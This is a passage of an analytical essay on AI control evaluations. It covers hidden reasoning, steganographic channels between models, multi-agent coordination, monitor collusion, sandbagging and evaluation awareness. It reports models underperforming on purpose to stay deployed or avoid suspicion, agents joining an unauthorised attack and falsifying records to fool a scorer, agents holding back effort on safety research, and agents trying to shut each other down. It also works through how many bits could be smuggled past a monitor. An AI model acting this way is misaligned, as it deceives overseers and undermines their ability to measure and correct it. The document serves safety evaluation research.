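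GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from filler because it was nearly perfect without it. It is therefore better at doing these sums without written reasoning than any model with a large gain. A ceiling should use a model's best accuracy without written reasoning rather than the improvement from filler, which can shrink as the model gets better.

A model that gains nothing from one kind of filler may gain from another. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds on Qwen3-235B. When the prompt included ten worked examples, counting didn't help the model multiply, but some other sequences did. The kinds that hurt performance most without examples were among the most helpful with them. Evaluators would have to search for the best filler for each model, then confirm the gain on fresh problems, because the best of 17 results is probably partly luck.

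A gain doesn't prove that the model was reasoning about the question, either. In one setting, the benefit remained even when the researchers prevented the filler positions from receiving any information from the question, so it must have come from something else, such as a change in how the model distributes its attention.

The same researchers tested whether filler could help a model follow a secret rule. Opus 4.5 had to multiply two numbers but answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised its success on those cases from 33.5 to 44.5 percent without making its other multiplications less accurate. A product is odd only when both numbers are odd, so the model only had to check the last digit of each number, yet even with filler it failed more than half the time. On two harder rules, its scores rose from 8.7 to 10.0 percent and from 0.3 to 1.2 percent. This is a very limited form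 of hidden reasoning, and Baherwani and colleagues do not claim that it would get past a monitor in realistic conditions.

Reasoning that a model does not write out may still be visible inside the network. In Qwen3-235B, researchers could predict the correct answer from the internal signals more accurately when the model was given helpful kinds of filler. Monitors that read those signals might therefore catch some of what a text monitor misses, although finding an answer in the signals does not show that the model used it.

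### Measuring a hidden message

Work on messages between models began earlier. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) defined steganography as sending a secret through a public channel so that the receiver learns something but someone who reads the whole channel can't detect the secret. Their evaluation framework, CASE, tested models alone and in groups that exchange messages.

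In the framework, the sender and receiver must share certain knowledge, including how to encode and decode a message, and stronger forms of concealment also require special skills. The researchers listed five such skills. Altering an existing text requires none of them, while the form that is undetectable even in theory requires four. Evaluators therefore can't infer much about the strongest form from a ceiling for crude hidden messages, but they can test the skills separately before any model can combine them.

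Motwani and colleagues found only limited steganographic abilities in the models of the time, though GPT-4 was significantly better than earlier models. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the finding about paraphrasing still applies to current safeguards. Paraphrasing every message does not fully prevent steganography, because a sender can hide information in the choice of what to say, and paraphrasing often makes the agents worse at their jobs.

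For a ceiling, a useful unit is the number of bits a model can hide in one document, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Suppose a model hides one of 16 equally likely messages in each 500-word report, and the receiver identifies the right one 80 percent of the time. With M possible messages, accuracy p and errors spread evenly, the receiver learns

log₂M + p·log₂p + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(M − 1))

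bits per report. For M = 16 and p = 0.8, this comes to 2.5 bits. A receiver who never made a mistake would learn 4.

A simple plan such as "Copy the file to the backup server on Friday night" has 50 characters. English carries roughly one bit per character because much of it is predictable, so an efficient sender would need about 50 bits, or 20 reports. If a monitor flagged 5 percent of such reports, all 20 would get through 36 percent of the time.

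An agent may be able to write twenty reports in less than a day. The sender would need fewer if both sides already had a list of 16 possible plans, since choosing one takes 4 bits, and a signal to begin takes 1 bit. An upper bound on bits per document is therefore useful only with a limit on how many documents the model can send and an assumption about what the receiver already knows.

Hiding reasoning would take far more text than hiding a short instruction. Two hundred words of reasoning contain about 1,100 bits, so a model that can hide 2.5 bits per 500 words would have to write 220,000 words to hide them. A model could pass on a short hidden instruction and still be unable to encode its reasoning, so the two abilities need separate upper limits.

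### Why the ceiling depends on training

Training can make reasoning less readable even if nobody intends it to. Motwani and colleagues explain this incentive for colluding agents, and the same logic applies to a single model's chain of thought. Suppose an honest solution earns 10 points of reward, a forbidden shortcut earns 2 more, and the grader deducts 5 if it detects the shortcut in the reasoning. An open shortcut then earns 7 points and a hidden one earns 12, so training favours the hidden shortcut even if the model had no prior intention to deceive.

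To avoid this, developers can keep the chain of thought away from whatever calculates the reward. Anthropic tries to do so, but a technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic does not know how much this changed the model, but thinks it may have affected the model's opaque reasoning or its ability to keep secrets.

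The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6, but it still mentioned the harmful side task in its reasoning on nearly every SHADE-Arena attempt at the highest setting. So this exposure doesn't always lead a model to hide its reasoning, and it can't by itself explain why Mythos Preview was better at hiding its reasoning. There is no version of Mythos Preview trained without the error for comparison.

Anthropic reported that reward code again had accidental access to chains of thought during the training of Mythos 5, in what it called a small fraction of episodes. According to Webull, the company later estimated the fraction at 2.7 percent or more and introduced controls intended to bring it below 0.1 percent. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and some of the oldest had an incentive to keep harmful content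 out of their reasoning. A habit of doing so could pass from one generation to the next even if reward code never had access to another chain of thought.

Training models for hidden reasoning has had mixed results. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to benefit more from filler, but the benefit did not last in testing. They also rewarded it for using its reasoning about one question to help answer another, but it learned other ways to earn the reward. A different reward did teach it to use visible words as private cues, which is a weaker form of hidden reasoning. These experiments used one model, so they don't show what a large developer's full training run could produce.

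A stand-in's score for opaque reasoning is therefore more reliable for models trained in a similar way. If reward code had access to much more of a new model's reasoning than of the stand-in's, the developer should repeat the tests even if the new model is weaker overall. The developer should also record this access, because test scores alone don't show it.

Some future models may not need to write out their reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues cite research on models that reason in an abstract language or pass signals repeatedly through the same layers, and expect developers to pursue such designs partly because they could be cheaper to run. Control results that relied on reading a chain of thought would not apply to a model that did its serious reasoning this way, however low it scored on the paraphrase and filler tests. A control evaluation could cover such a model only if the monitor never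 saw the stand-in's reasoning and the stand-in could reason just as well without writing.

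## Tests of coordination between models

Coordination is an ability of a group of models, unlike stealth, subtle sabotage and hidden reasoning, which a model has or lacks by itself. Testing a model alone therefore can't establish an upper bound on how well a group can coordinate.

Suppose an attack needs four pieces of information, and an agent working alone has a 30 percent chance of finding each one. A single agent has a 0.8 percent chance of finding all four. If ten agents work without communicating, the chance that at least one of them finds all four is 7.8 percent. If the ten share what they find, different agents can find different pieces, and the group's chance of getting all four is 89 percent. The rise from 0.8 to 7.8 percent comes from the number of copies, which a developer can fix as a condition of the deployment. The rise from 7.8 to 89 percent comes from working together, without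 any agent becoming more skilled.

Copies of a model can coordinate without messages if they tend to make the same choice. They can also send messages, openly or hidden in ordinary text. When one model monitors another, the monitor can judge it too leniently. Each of these needs its own test because a safeguard against one may not work against the others. For example, blocking messages doesn't stop copies from making the same choice.

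### Matching choices without messages

A simple test gives two copies of a model the same ten options in separate conversations and tells each to pick whatever the other will pick. Copies that chose at random would match 10 percent of the time. In 100 pairs, chance would produce 16 or more matches only about 4 percent of the time, so the test can detect even a modest ability to coordinate.

A match rate above 10 percent shows that the choices are related, but the copies may not have been trying to match. Suppose that when nobody mentions a partner, each copy picks "blue" half the time and spreads its other choices evenly. Two copies then match 28 percent of the time out of habit. Evaluators should run the test with and without the instruction to match. If the instruction raises the rate from 28 to 80 percent, the increase measures the ability to coordinate. Shared habits also matter, because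 they could by themselves make several copies of a monitor miss the same attack.

A score for pairs doesn't show how well a larger group can coordinate. If each copy picks the favourite option 80 percent of the time, two copies match about 64 percent of the time, but five copies all match only about 33 percent of the time.

At least one figure comes from agents doing ordinary work. In Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents, as described by hyrax.dev, 18 of 30 agents building a game chose the same name for a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository). Two agents picked at random would both have used that name 35 percent of the time. Nobody had told them to match, so this is evidence of habit. The 35 percent figure can't be compared with a chance rate, because nobody knows how many names the agents might have considered.

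Other joint actions require copies to make different choices, and one of Anthropic's safety arguments depends on how well they can do this. In April 2026, Anthropic argued that a hostile Mythos Preview would probably attack more than once, assuming that decisions to attack were roughly independent. If each of n copies with a good opportunity attacks with probability p, the chance of exactly one attack is np(1 − p)^(n−1). This chance is highest when p = 1/n, where it is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), or 50 percent for two copies, 44 percent for three and about 37 percent for a large number. Copies that could work out which one should attack would produce exactly one attack every time.

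Evaluators could test this with a harmless action. They would give ten copies of a model different jobs and tell them all that exactly one should take the action. If each copy acted independently and with the same probability, exactly one would act at most 39 percent of the time. A higher rate would mean that the copies were using differences between their situations to decide who should act, and evaluators could no longer safely assume that they act independently.

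Copies that all make the same decisions pose the opposite problem. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) warns of "sudden turns", in which something in a shared environment makes many agents misbehave at once without a common plan. Monitors would have plenty of evidence, but people would have very little time to act on it.

### The July 2026 incident

The best evidence about agents that can send messages comes from an accident during a cybersecurity test, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

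Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but believed it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

The group also divided its work. While it was active, one agent handed out about 10 percent of assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents' runs at random and found that 9 had received work that could be traced to that agent. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chances on their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results.

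Testing models one at a time would probably have underestimated their maximum capability. METR judged that the group had reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some of the experiments were impossible for a lone agent, so every model would have scored zero on them. Individual tests would also have recorded an agent that sacrificed its own task as simply having failed.

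It is unclear how much too low the ceiling would have been, because there was no comparison group of isolated agents with the same total computing power. By 13 July, the end of the period METR investigated, the agents had not achieved their main aim of finding a general way to fool the system scoring their test. METR found it hard to tell how much the coordination had helped them and how much it had distracted them.

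The incident is also weak evidence about coordination under normal oversight. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for these tests and was using models that were less likely to refuse cybersecurity tasks. In the cases METR saw, agents that set out to falsify records of their actions were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

Other companies' models have coordinated without permission too. The UK AI Security Institute found copies of Mythos 5 coordinating with agents in other test runs, according to Anderson. Anthropic reports that each of its cybersecurity incidents involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents. These incidents are little evidence of whether those models could have coordinated if they had found other agents.

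### Agents that share a workspace

The message board in July was unauthorised, but developers also give agents shared workspaces on purpose. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a case in which agents held back effort on a safety research task, and their reluctance spread to other agents through a shared notebook. Staff took about three days to notice because they were watching overall performance figures, which kept rising.

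The agents had written their reasons in the notebook, where anyone could read them, so an upper bound on how much information a model can hide in a message would not have helped. The relevant measurements are how easily one agent's note changes another's behaviour and how many agents read the note.

Suppose each agent that reads a reluctant note has a 2 percent chance of becoming reluctant and writing a similar note. In a workspace where each note gets 20 new readers, each reluctant agent affects 0.4 others on average, and one initial case leads to about 1.7 cases in total before the reluctance dies out. In a workspace where each note gets 60 new readers, each reluctant agent affects 1.2 others on average, and the reluctance can spread through the whole group. The agents are equally easy to influence in both workspaces, so a test on one agent could give the same score for a group where reluctance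 dies out and one where it spreads widely.

Evaluators could measure this by planting one such note in groups of different sizes and counting how many agents change their behaviour. The risk may be manageable for now. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents was easy to mitigate.

In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, Claude agents with conflicting goals for the same codebase tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. When a control evaluation uses a group of agents as the stand-in, they therefore need to share the same harmful aim. Otherwise they may work against one another, and the evaluation will underestimate what a united group could do.

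### Detecting covert collusion

When agents belong to different organisations, a monitor may be unable to see their reasoning or inspect their internals. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) considers what the monitor could still learn from their messages, tool use and timing. In one example, agents working for rival suppliers secretly agree who will win each round of an auction, though each bid looks reasonable by itself.

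Ghanem concludes that this kind of monitoring is useful only above a threshold rate of hidden communication. The conclusion comes from theory, because the numbers in the paper's results tables are placeholders for experiments that Ghanem has yet to run. If a monitor wrongly flags a share α of innocent activity, its chance of catching collusion is at most

α + √(ε/2),

where ε measures how much the colluding agents' visible behaviour differs statistically from ordinary behaviour. With α at 1 percent and ε at 0.005, no monitor could catch more than 6 percent of cases. If it saw only half the colluders' messages, the limit would be about 4.5 percent.

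Those limits apply to a single decision. If a monitor pooled evidence from 100 independent rounds, the total ε would be 0.5, and the limit would rise from 6 to 51 percent. Slow collusion therefore becomes easier to catch the longer it goes on, if someone keeps the records and examines them together.

The limit given by the formula falls smoothly as ε shrinks, so the formula alone doesn't produce a threshold. A threshold exists only if agents can send some information while leaving practically no statistical trace. Ghanem expects the threshold to be around one bit per round for agents without tools and lower for agents with tools, but nobody has measured it.

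Even a low rate could do harm. Naming the winner among eight bidders takes three bits, and the settings Ghanem proposes need only one to three bits per round. Agents may also collude without hiding any messages, by choosing which true statements to make. So if a monitor finds nothing in a group's messages, a developer can't conclude that the group is unable to coordinate.

### A monitor that favours the model it watches

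A monitor might fail to flag harm by a copy or close relative of itself, either to protect the other model or because the two share blind spots. The safeguard is weaker in both cases. To measure the effect, evaluators can have two models monitor each other's attacks as well as their own. The catch rates below are invented.

| Monitor | Catches attacks by X | Catches attacks by Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 85% |
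| Model Y | 80% | 75% |

The 15-point gap between Y's attacks and X's own in X's row may not all be favouritism, because Y's attacks could be easier to catch. Averaging it with Y's corresponding gap of 5 points corrects for this and gives an average favouritism of 10 points. This calculation assumes that a monitor's skill and an attack's difficulty add together, and that both models favour themselves equally.

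Anthropic used Claude models extensively to grade and monitor Mythos Preview. In April, under the heading "Limited opportunity for collusion", it wrote that it thought it unlikely the models had cooperated to hide misalignment. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they had selected without relying on a model's scores. They found few important problems that the models had missed and no signs of deliberate tampering.

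Anthropic also ran small tests in which a misaligned monitor might deliberately ignore bad behaviour by another copy of the same model. Nothing concerning happened, but Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the grading, and Anthropic thought the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

Despite the heading, the models had plenty of opportunity to collude, because Claude models served as graders and monitors, and most of this is evidence that they didn't. The tests also measured only whether the models were inclined to collude. To find an upper limit on the harm collusion could cause, evaluators would need to tell a monitor to protect its copies and measure how much harm it could let through unnoticed.

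A limit on opportunity could still replace a ceiling, because an ability does no harm if the deployment gives the model no way to use it. How practical this is depends on the kind of coordination. Developers can replace a biased monitor with one from a different model family, as Anderson recommends. Or they can assume in the control evaluation that a related monitor catches nothing, and check whether the other safeguards are enough.

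Messages are harder to rule out, as the July incident showed. A developer that relies on isolation should therefore have its agents try to reach one another before deployment, and repeat the test whenever their shared software changes. Isolation also isn't an option when the agents' job is to work together.

### Which group sizes current tests cover

Developers publish few tests of groups of models. In August 2026, Anderson knew of only two in system cards: some basic tests of group capabilities for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, in which models compete to make money. Claude agents formed illegal cartels in the Arena, but that behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left certain training out of Claude Opus 4.8. A model that forms no cartels in a test may therefore still be able to form them.

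Anthropic's main claim about covert capabilities also doesn't seem to cover coordination. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the August document, lists the evidence that Anthropic's models lack strong covert capabilities. That evidence covers opaque reasoning, keeping things out of the chain of thought, disguising actions and choosing when to act.

Other experiments and plans involve groups of very different sizes.

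| Group | Number of agents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ghanem's planned experiments | 4, 8 and 16 | Detecting covert collusion |
| Anthropic's game-building run | 30 | Building a game |
| Anthropic's search for software flaws | 45 | Finding out whether cooperation helps |
| OpenAI agents in July 2026 | About 1,200 | None; the communication was unauthorised |

Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, the same instructions and access to a shared forum, and the agents reviewed one another's work. Anderson reports that such groups found about as many flaws as agents working separately, after Anthropic adjusted for the amount of text processed. He suspects that coordination helps more in real attacks, because agents working in parallel can do more before defenders respond.

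These agents were cooperating openly on a permitted task, so the result is weak evidence about covert coordination. Evaluators could adapt the design by giving the group a secret aim and having a monitor read the forum and every agent's activity. The score would be how often the group achieved its aim before the monitor raised an alarm. It would apply only to the monitor, communication channels and number of agents tested.

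Results from small groups may not extend to large ones. A group of 45 agents contains 990 pairs that might communicate, and a group of 1,200 contains about 719,000. More agents could find more ways to help one another, or they could interfere with one another, as some did in July. Until evaluators have tested several group sizes, a developer could limit the deployment to the largest size tested.

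A group may also include agents based on several models, as in OpenAI's July test. A new model that coordinates badly with its own copies might still direct older models well, so evaluators would need to test it in the mixed groups where it will work.

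## Whether a low score shows a real limit

To apply a control result to a new model, a developer compares the stand-in's score, which has to show that the stand-in was at least as skilled as the ceiling, with the new model's score, which has to show that the new model is no more skilled than that. Tests are good at showing the first, because a model that completes a hidden side task in 10 percent of runs must be able to complete it. A model that never completes it might lack the skill, but it might also have had a bad prompt or failed on purpose. A test score is therefore roughly a lower bound on ability, whereas premise 4, that the new model is below every ceiling, needs an upper bound.

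A score is only roughly a lower bound on ability, because scores can also overstate it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. If a stand-in earned its score that way, the ceiling based on that score would be too high.

Sometimes evaluators can't find an upper bound on a model's abilities because their tasks are too easy. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to get a quick upper bound, but the model did too well to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend across earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic. Most tests of covert capabilities instead produce low scores, and evaluators have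 to decide whether those scores show a real limit.

A low score can mislead if the evaluators did not bring out the model's best performance, if the model underperformed deliberately, or if the test is harder for the model than causing the harm developers fear.

### Bringing out a model's best performance

Evaluators have three main methods of elicitation, and each deals with a different explanation for a low score.

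| Method | Explanation it tests | Result for Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | The original prompt suited the model badly | No significant gain |
| A variant trained to refuse less | The model was reluctant to do something harmful | Slightly lower score |
| Training on the task itself | The model lacked practice, or was holding back for some other reason | Not tried |

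The result for the variant is useful because a model can be reluctant without saying so. If the normal model had been failing on purpose because the side tasks were harmful, the variant, which was trained to comply with harmful requests, should have done better. But a model might also fail on purpose to look harmless, and that training might not remove this motive. Anthropic accepts that it can't rule this out, since Mythos Preview could probably tell that the tasks were tests.

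Training on the task can reveal a model's ability even if the model is holding back. Suppose a model shows its real ability in only 1 of every 1,000 attempts, and evaluators let it try each problem 64 times. On about 6 percent of problems, at least one attempt will show that ability. Rewarding those attempts makes similar ones more common, so the score rises. If the model never shows its ability, evaluators have no such attempts to reward and must train it on good solutions from another source.

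This training works well for maths, where evaluators can check an answer however the model reached it. They have no equivalent check for secret keeping. The obvious measure of success is that a monitor found nothing, so the training rewards anything that gets past that monitor, including habits that would not fool any other reader. Anthropic also expects simple versions of such training to inflate scores.

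If evaluators used Anthropic's alternative, which is to train a hidden goal into the model, they would need to confirm that the model had adopted the goal. A model that had barely learned the goal would have little to reveal, so evaluators could easily mistake it for one that is very good at hiding the goal.

Evaluators can also raise scores by using more compute for each answer. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought that Claude Opus 4 might reliably do hour-long software tasks with very expensive surrounding software, such as a system that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. If each attempt at a yes-or-no question is right 55 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of 1,001 attempts is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. METR didn't think this made Opus 4 much more dangerous, partly because such a system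 would be impractical. A ceiling likewise only has to allow for resources that the model could get in the deployment.

### Models that fail on purpose

Evaluators have already seen models underperform deliberately. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, describes tests of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. In its written reasoning, Muse Spark named both Apollo and METR and called test scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It also underperformed on purpose so that it would stay in use. Anthropic found one transcript in which Mythos Preview had several unfairly good solutions to a test of AI research ability and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

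Those models left evidence in their transcripts. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) considers a model that leaves none, and proves that nobody can use behaviour alone to distinguish a weaker model from a stronger one imitating it perfectly.

A strong model can imitate a weaker one exactly if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the weaker one can. To prove this, let P(s) be everything about an input s that can affect the strong model's reply, and let Q(s) be the same for the weaker model. Under this condition, P(s) determines Q(s), so Q(s) = h(P(s)) for some function h. If the weaker model's reply is r(Q(s)), the strong model can reply with r(h(P(s))), which is the same reply to every input. Evaluators who see only replies then cannot tell the two models apart, however perceptive they are and however they arrange the questions. Similarly, nobody could identify a grandmaster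 from the moves if the grandmaster always played exactly as a particular club player would.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The same input always gets the same reply, so the model carries no memory from one question to the next. (Any random numbers used to choose a reply count as part of the input.)
- The imitation is exact.
- The strong model can tell apart everything the weaker one can. Language models should find this easy, because a model that can repeat an input word for word can distinguish it from every other input.
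- The strong model knows how the weaker one behaves and can work out its replies. Mahran proves that a suitable rule for replying exists, but not that any real model could find or compute it.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. To look weak, a model only has to resemble some honest, weaker model, and evaluators don't know exactly how an honest version of a new model would behave. Mythos Preview, for example, wouldn't have to imitate Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, which would require information about which tasks Opus 4.6 fails and how it gives itself away. Mahran points out that a failed imitation looks like a different honest model unless evaluators have some independent idea of what honest models do.

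Mahran concludes that any safety case that relies only on behavioural tests to show a model lacks an ability must assume the model cooperated. This is awkward for the argument from capability ceilings, because a control evaluation is supposed to work without trusting the model, and Premise 4 requires some trust. The developer can doubt that the model will always behave well, but must either believe that it tried on these tests or find evidence that doesn't depend on whether it tried.

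### Reasons to doubt that a model is holding back

In 2025, Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, because people would give it less work and less access. METR disagreed, arguing that such a model might hide its capabilities to avoid attention, or to mislead researchers about the long-term trend, while it waited for a more powerful successor or a better opportunity. Anthropic's argument is even weaker for covert capabilities, because a model that excels at ordinary work but fails every stealth test loses no access. Under a policy of capability ceilings, its low scores would also exempt it from a new control evaluation.

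Anthropic also points to the trend in scores on secret side tasks, which have risen plausibly from one model to the next. It doubts that Mythos Preview could have aimed for a score slightly above its predecessors' without writing down any of the planning. But a smooth trend doesn't prove that the scores reflect what the models can do. If three successive models could succeed undetected in 5, 10 and 20 percent of runs, and each deliberately failed in four-fifths of those runs, their scores would be 1, 2 and 4 percent, which is an equally smooth trend.

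The level of the score is probably better evidence than the trend. The easiest way to hide an ability is to fail every time. On SHADE-Arena, that would have given Mythos Preview about the same score as earlier models and attracted less attention than the 3.8 percent it got. So the score is some evidence against crude sandbagging. The harder versions of the rare-action test provide no such evidence, because every model scored zero and a model could match that by failing every time.

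Two other tests go against the trend. Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview at keeping a password and acting rarely. Anthropic still thought sandbagging was unlikely, because a strategy that produced such a plausible pattern would probably have left some trace in the model's reasoning. On the rare-action test, the "yes-aversion" in the transcripts is better evidence than the trend, because it identifies a cause of the low score.

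The argument about missing traces depends on how much a sandbagging model would have to write down. METR thought a model might intuitively avoid mentioning misaligned goals, or might learn to avoid it in training, especially if the training had put pressure on its chain of thought. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure on Opus 4 was negligible, but after investigating further, Anthropic found that this might not be true. METR also thought a model might learn to recognise tests without reasoning about it in writing. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low, partly because the model's capabilities were so limited.

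Evidence from inside the network doesn't depend on what a model writes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal signals in words and another to reconstruct the signals from the description. The reconstruction works only if the description contains real information about the signals. During the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, this method found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. The researchers corroborated these findings with other methods.

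Finding nothing inside the network would mean much less. The training doesn't explicitly reward accurate explanations, so a description might leave out the important part. Mahran argues more generally that a probe can show that a model makes a distinction, but can rule one out only if the probe loses none of the information it reads.

Adding random noise to a model's weights can also expose sandbagging, according to earlier findings that Mahran discusses. Noise should normally make a model worse, so if its score goes up, the noise may have disrupted an effort to do badly. Mahran predicts a smaller rise on tasks that need more layers of processing, presumably because the noise also damages the ability being tested. If so, the method may work less well for long covert tasks than for simple questions.

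### Tests unlike the harm

A model can try its hardest on a test and still be more dangerous than its score implies, if the test is harder than causing harm in real use. Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case raised a similar objection, finding only weak support for its claims about real deployment. METR also says Anthropic had not explained how it estimated the difficulty of the harmful acts it was worried about, particularly undermining safety research and poisoning training data.

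Suppose tests show that a model can hide its work on tasks that would take a skilled person up to ten minutes. If corrupting a dataset unnoticed would take three hours, the model is probably too weak to do it. But if nobody checks the dataset and corrupting it would take five minutes, the same score is no reassurance. METR recommended that Anthropic say how long a task would have to be before the model could no longer hide its work. That would help, but the developer would also have to estimate how long the harmful task takes under its own safeguards.

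Evaluators can make tests more realistic by starting from real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, describes taking anonymised conversations from a recent deployment and having the new model continue from their openings. This should give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. However, the method measures what the model tends to do, and few ordinary conversations call for covert skill. To measure that skill, evaluators would have to combine the method with something like Anthropic's hidden goal.

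### What models do when they suspect a test

A model that imitated a weaker one all the time would do no more harm than the weaker one. To do more harm, a sandbagging model has to stop imitating at some point, so it needs some way to tell tests from real use, which better evaluation awareness makes easier.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the awareness scores in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 are higher than those for the company's other recent models.

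| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures measure whether a model's awareness of the test was connected to what it did. An AI investigator with tools for reading the network's internal signals examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence of awareness is weak or unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more means the signals connect the awareness to a concrete choice. So the 43 percent leaves out transcripts in which Mythos 5.2 may have recognised a test but acted no differently.

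Cheema complains that the card gives little or no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The model might have behaved better, or treated the evaluation as a game. The figures also come from audits of general behaviour, so they don't show how often awareness lowers scores on tests of stealth.

Evidence from 2025 suggested that models behaved better when they suspected a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced it. In April 2026, Anthropic found a similar but milder effect when it suppressed the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little.

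*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its results, but telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect. Giving the correct purpose and giving an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions.

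Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes a similar finding by Google DeepMind researchers. Gemini didn't reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial, and it took more unethical actions when it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or capability challenge.

The newest models may respond more strongly to a simple announcement. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent when the prompt included a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the main comparison used one environment and the line that had seemed most revealing in earlier tests. The line also mentioned what the benchmark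 measured, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

These experiments all measured how models chose to behave, whereas a capability test measures what they can do. Knowing that it is being tested need not lower a model's score, just as most students still do their best in an exam. But a model that expects a high score to count against it may underperform deliberately. Evaluators could check for this by giving the model the same stealth test with different explanations, such as a puzzle, a safety check or no explanation at all, and comparing its highest score with the ceiling. If it succeeded in 4 percent of runs when the test was described as a safety check and 12 percent when it was described as a puzzle, they would compare the 12 percent with the ceiling.

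That would work only while models believed the explanations. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, suggests removing details of specific evaluations and oversight methods from the text that models learn from, but admits that the case for this relies heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments. Even a model without that knowledge could still recognise a test that looked artificial.

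### The circularity objection

Part of Anthropic's argument about Mythos Preview is circular. The model scores low on tests of covert capabilities, so Anthropic infers that those capabilities are weak. The model might be sandbagging, but Anthropic thinks this unlikely because sandbagging convincingly, with no visible reasoning about it, would require strong covert capabilities. That reason counts against sandbagging only if the model's covert capabilities are weak, which is what the tests are supposed to establish.

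Evidence about the model's motives doesn't easily settle whether a low score shows a real limit. Anthropic trusts its alignment assessment partly because it thinks Mythos Preview couldn't keep a misaligned goal secret, but some of its evidence for that comes from tests that a misaligned model might have failed on purpose. Anthropic lists possible sandbagging as one reason it has only moderate confidence in its conclusions.

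A low score with clean transcripts can rule out a clumsy sandbagger, which has strong covert capabilities but would give itself away if it hid them. It can't rule out a skilled sandbagger, which could hide them perfectly. Suppose that before testing, a developer gives a new model a 90 percent chance of having weak covert capabilities, an 8 percent chance of being a clumsy sandbagger, and a 2 percent chance of being a skilled one. If the model then scores low and its transcripts look clean, the chance that it is weak rises to about 98 percent. But the odds of a weak model over a skilled sandbagger are still 45 to 1, as they were before the test, and only other evidence can change them.

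Some of that evidence comes from earlier models, because if covert ability grows gradually, developers should see clumsy sandbaggers before skilled ones. Anthropic argues in a similar way that models up to Opus 4.6 would have shown some intermediate failures before any of them could hide a misaligned goal for months. It gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than in previous releases. Muse Spark and the one Mythos Preview transcript look rather like the clumsy stage. If so, developers are getting the warning they hoped for, but they can't assume the next model will be equally clumsy.

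Tests that give a model no obvious reason to fail also help. Anthropic thinks sandbagging is less of a risk on maths problems because the consequences of doing well or badly aren't obvious to the model. A model that does poorly at maths without written reasoning probably can't work out an elaborate sandbagging plan without it either. This is the best independent support for Anthropic's argument, but it applies only to elaborate plans. A model could follow a simple rule, such as failing anything that looks like a test of deception, with hardly any reasoning.

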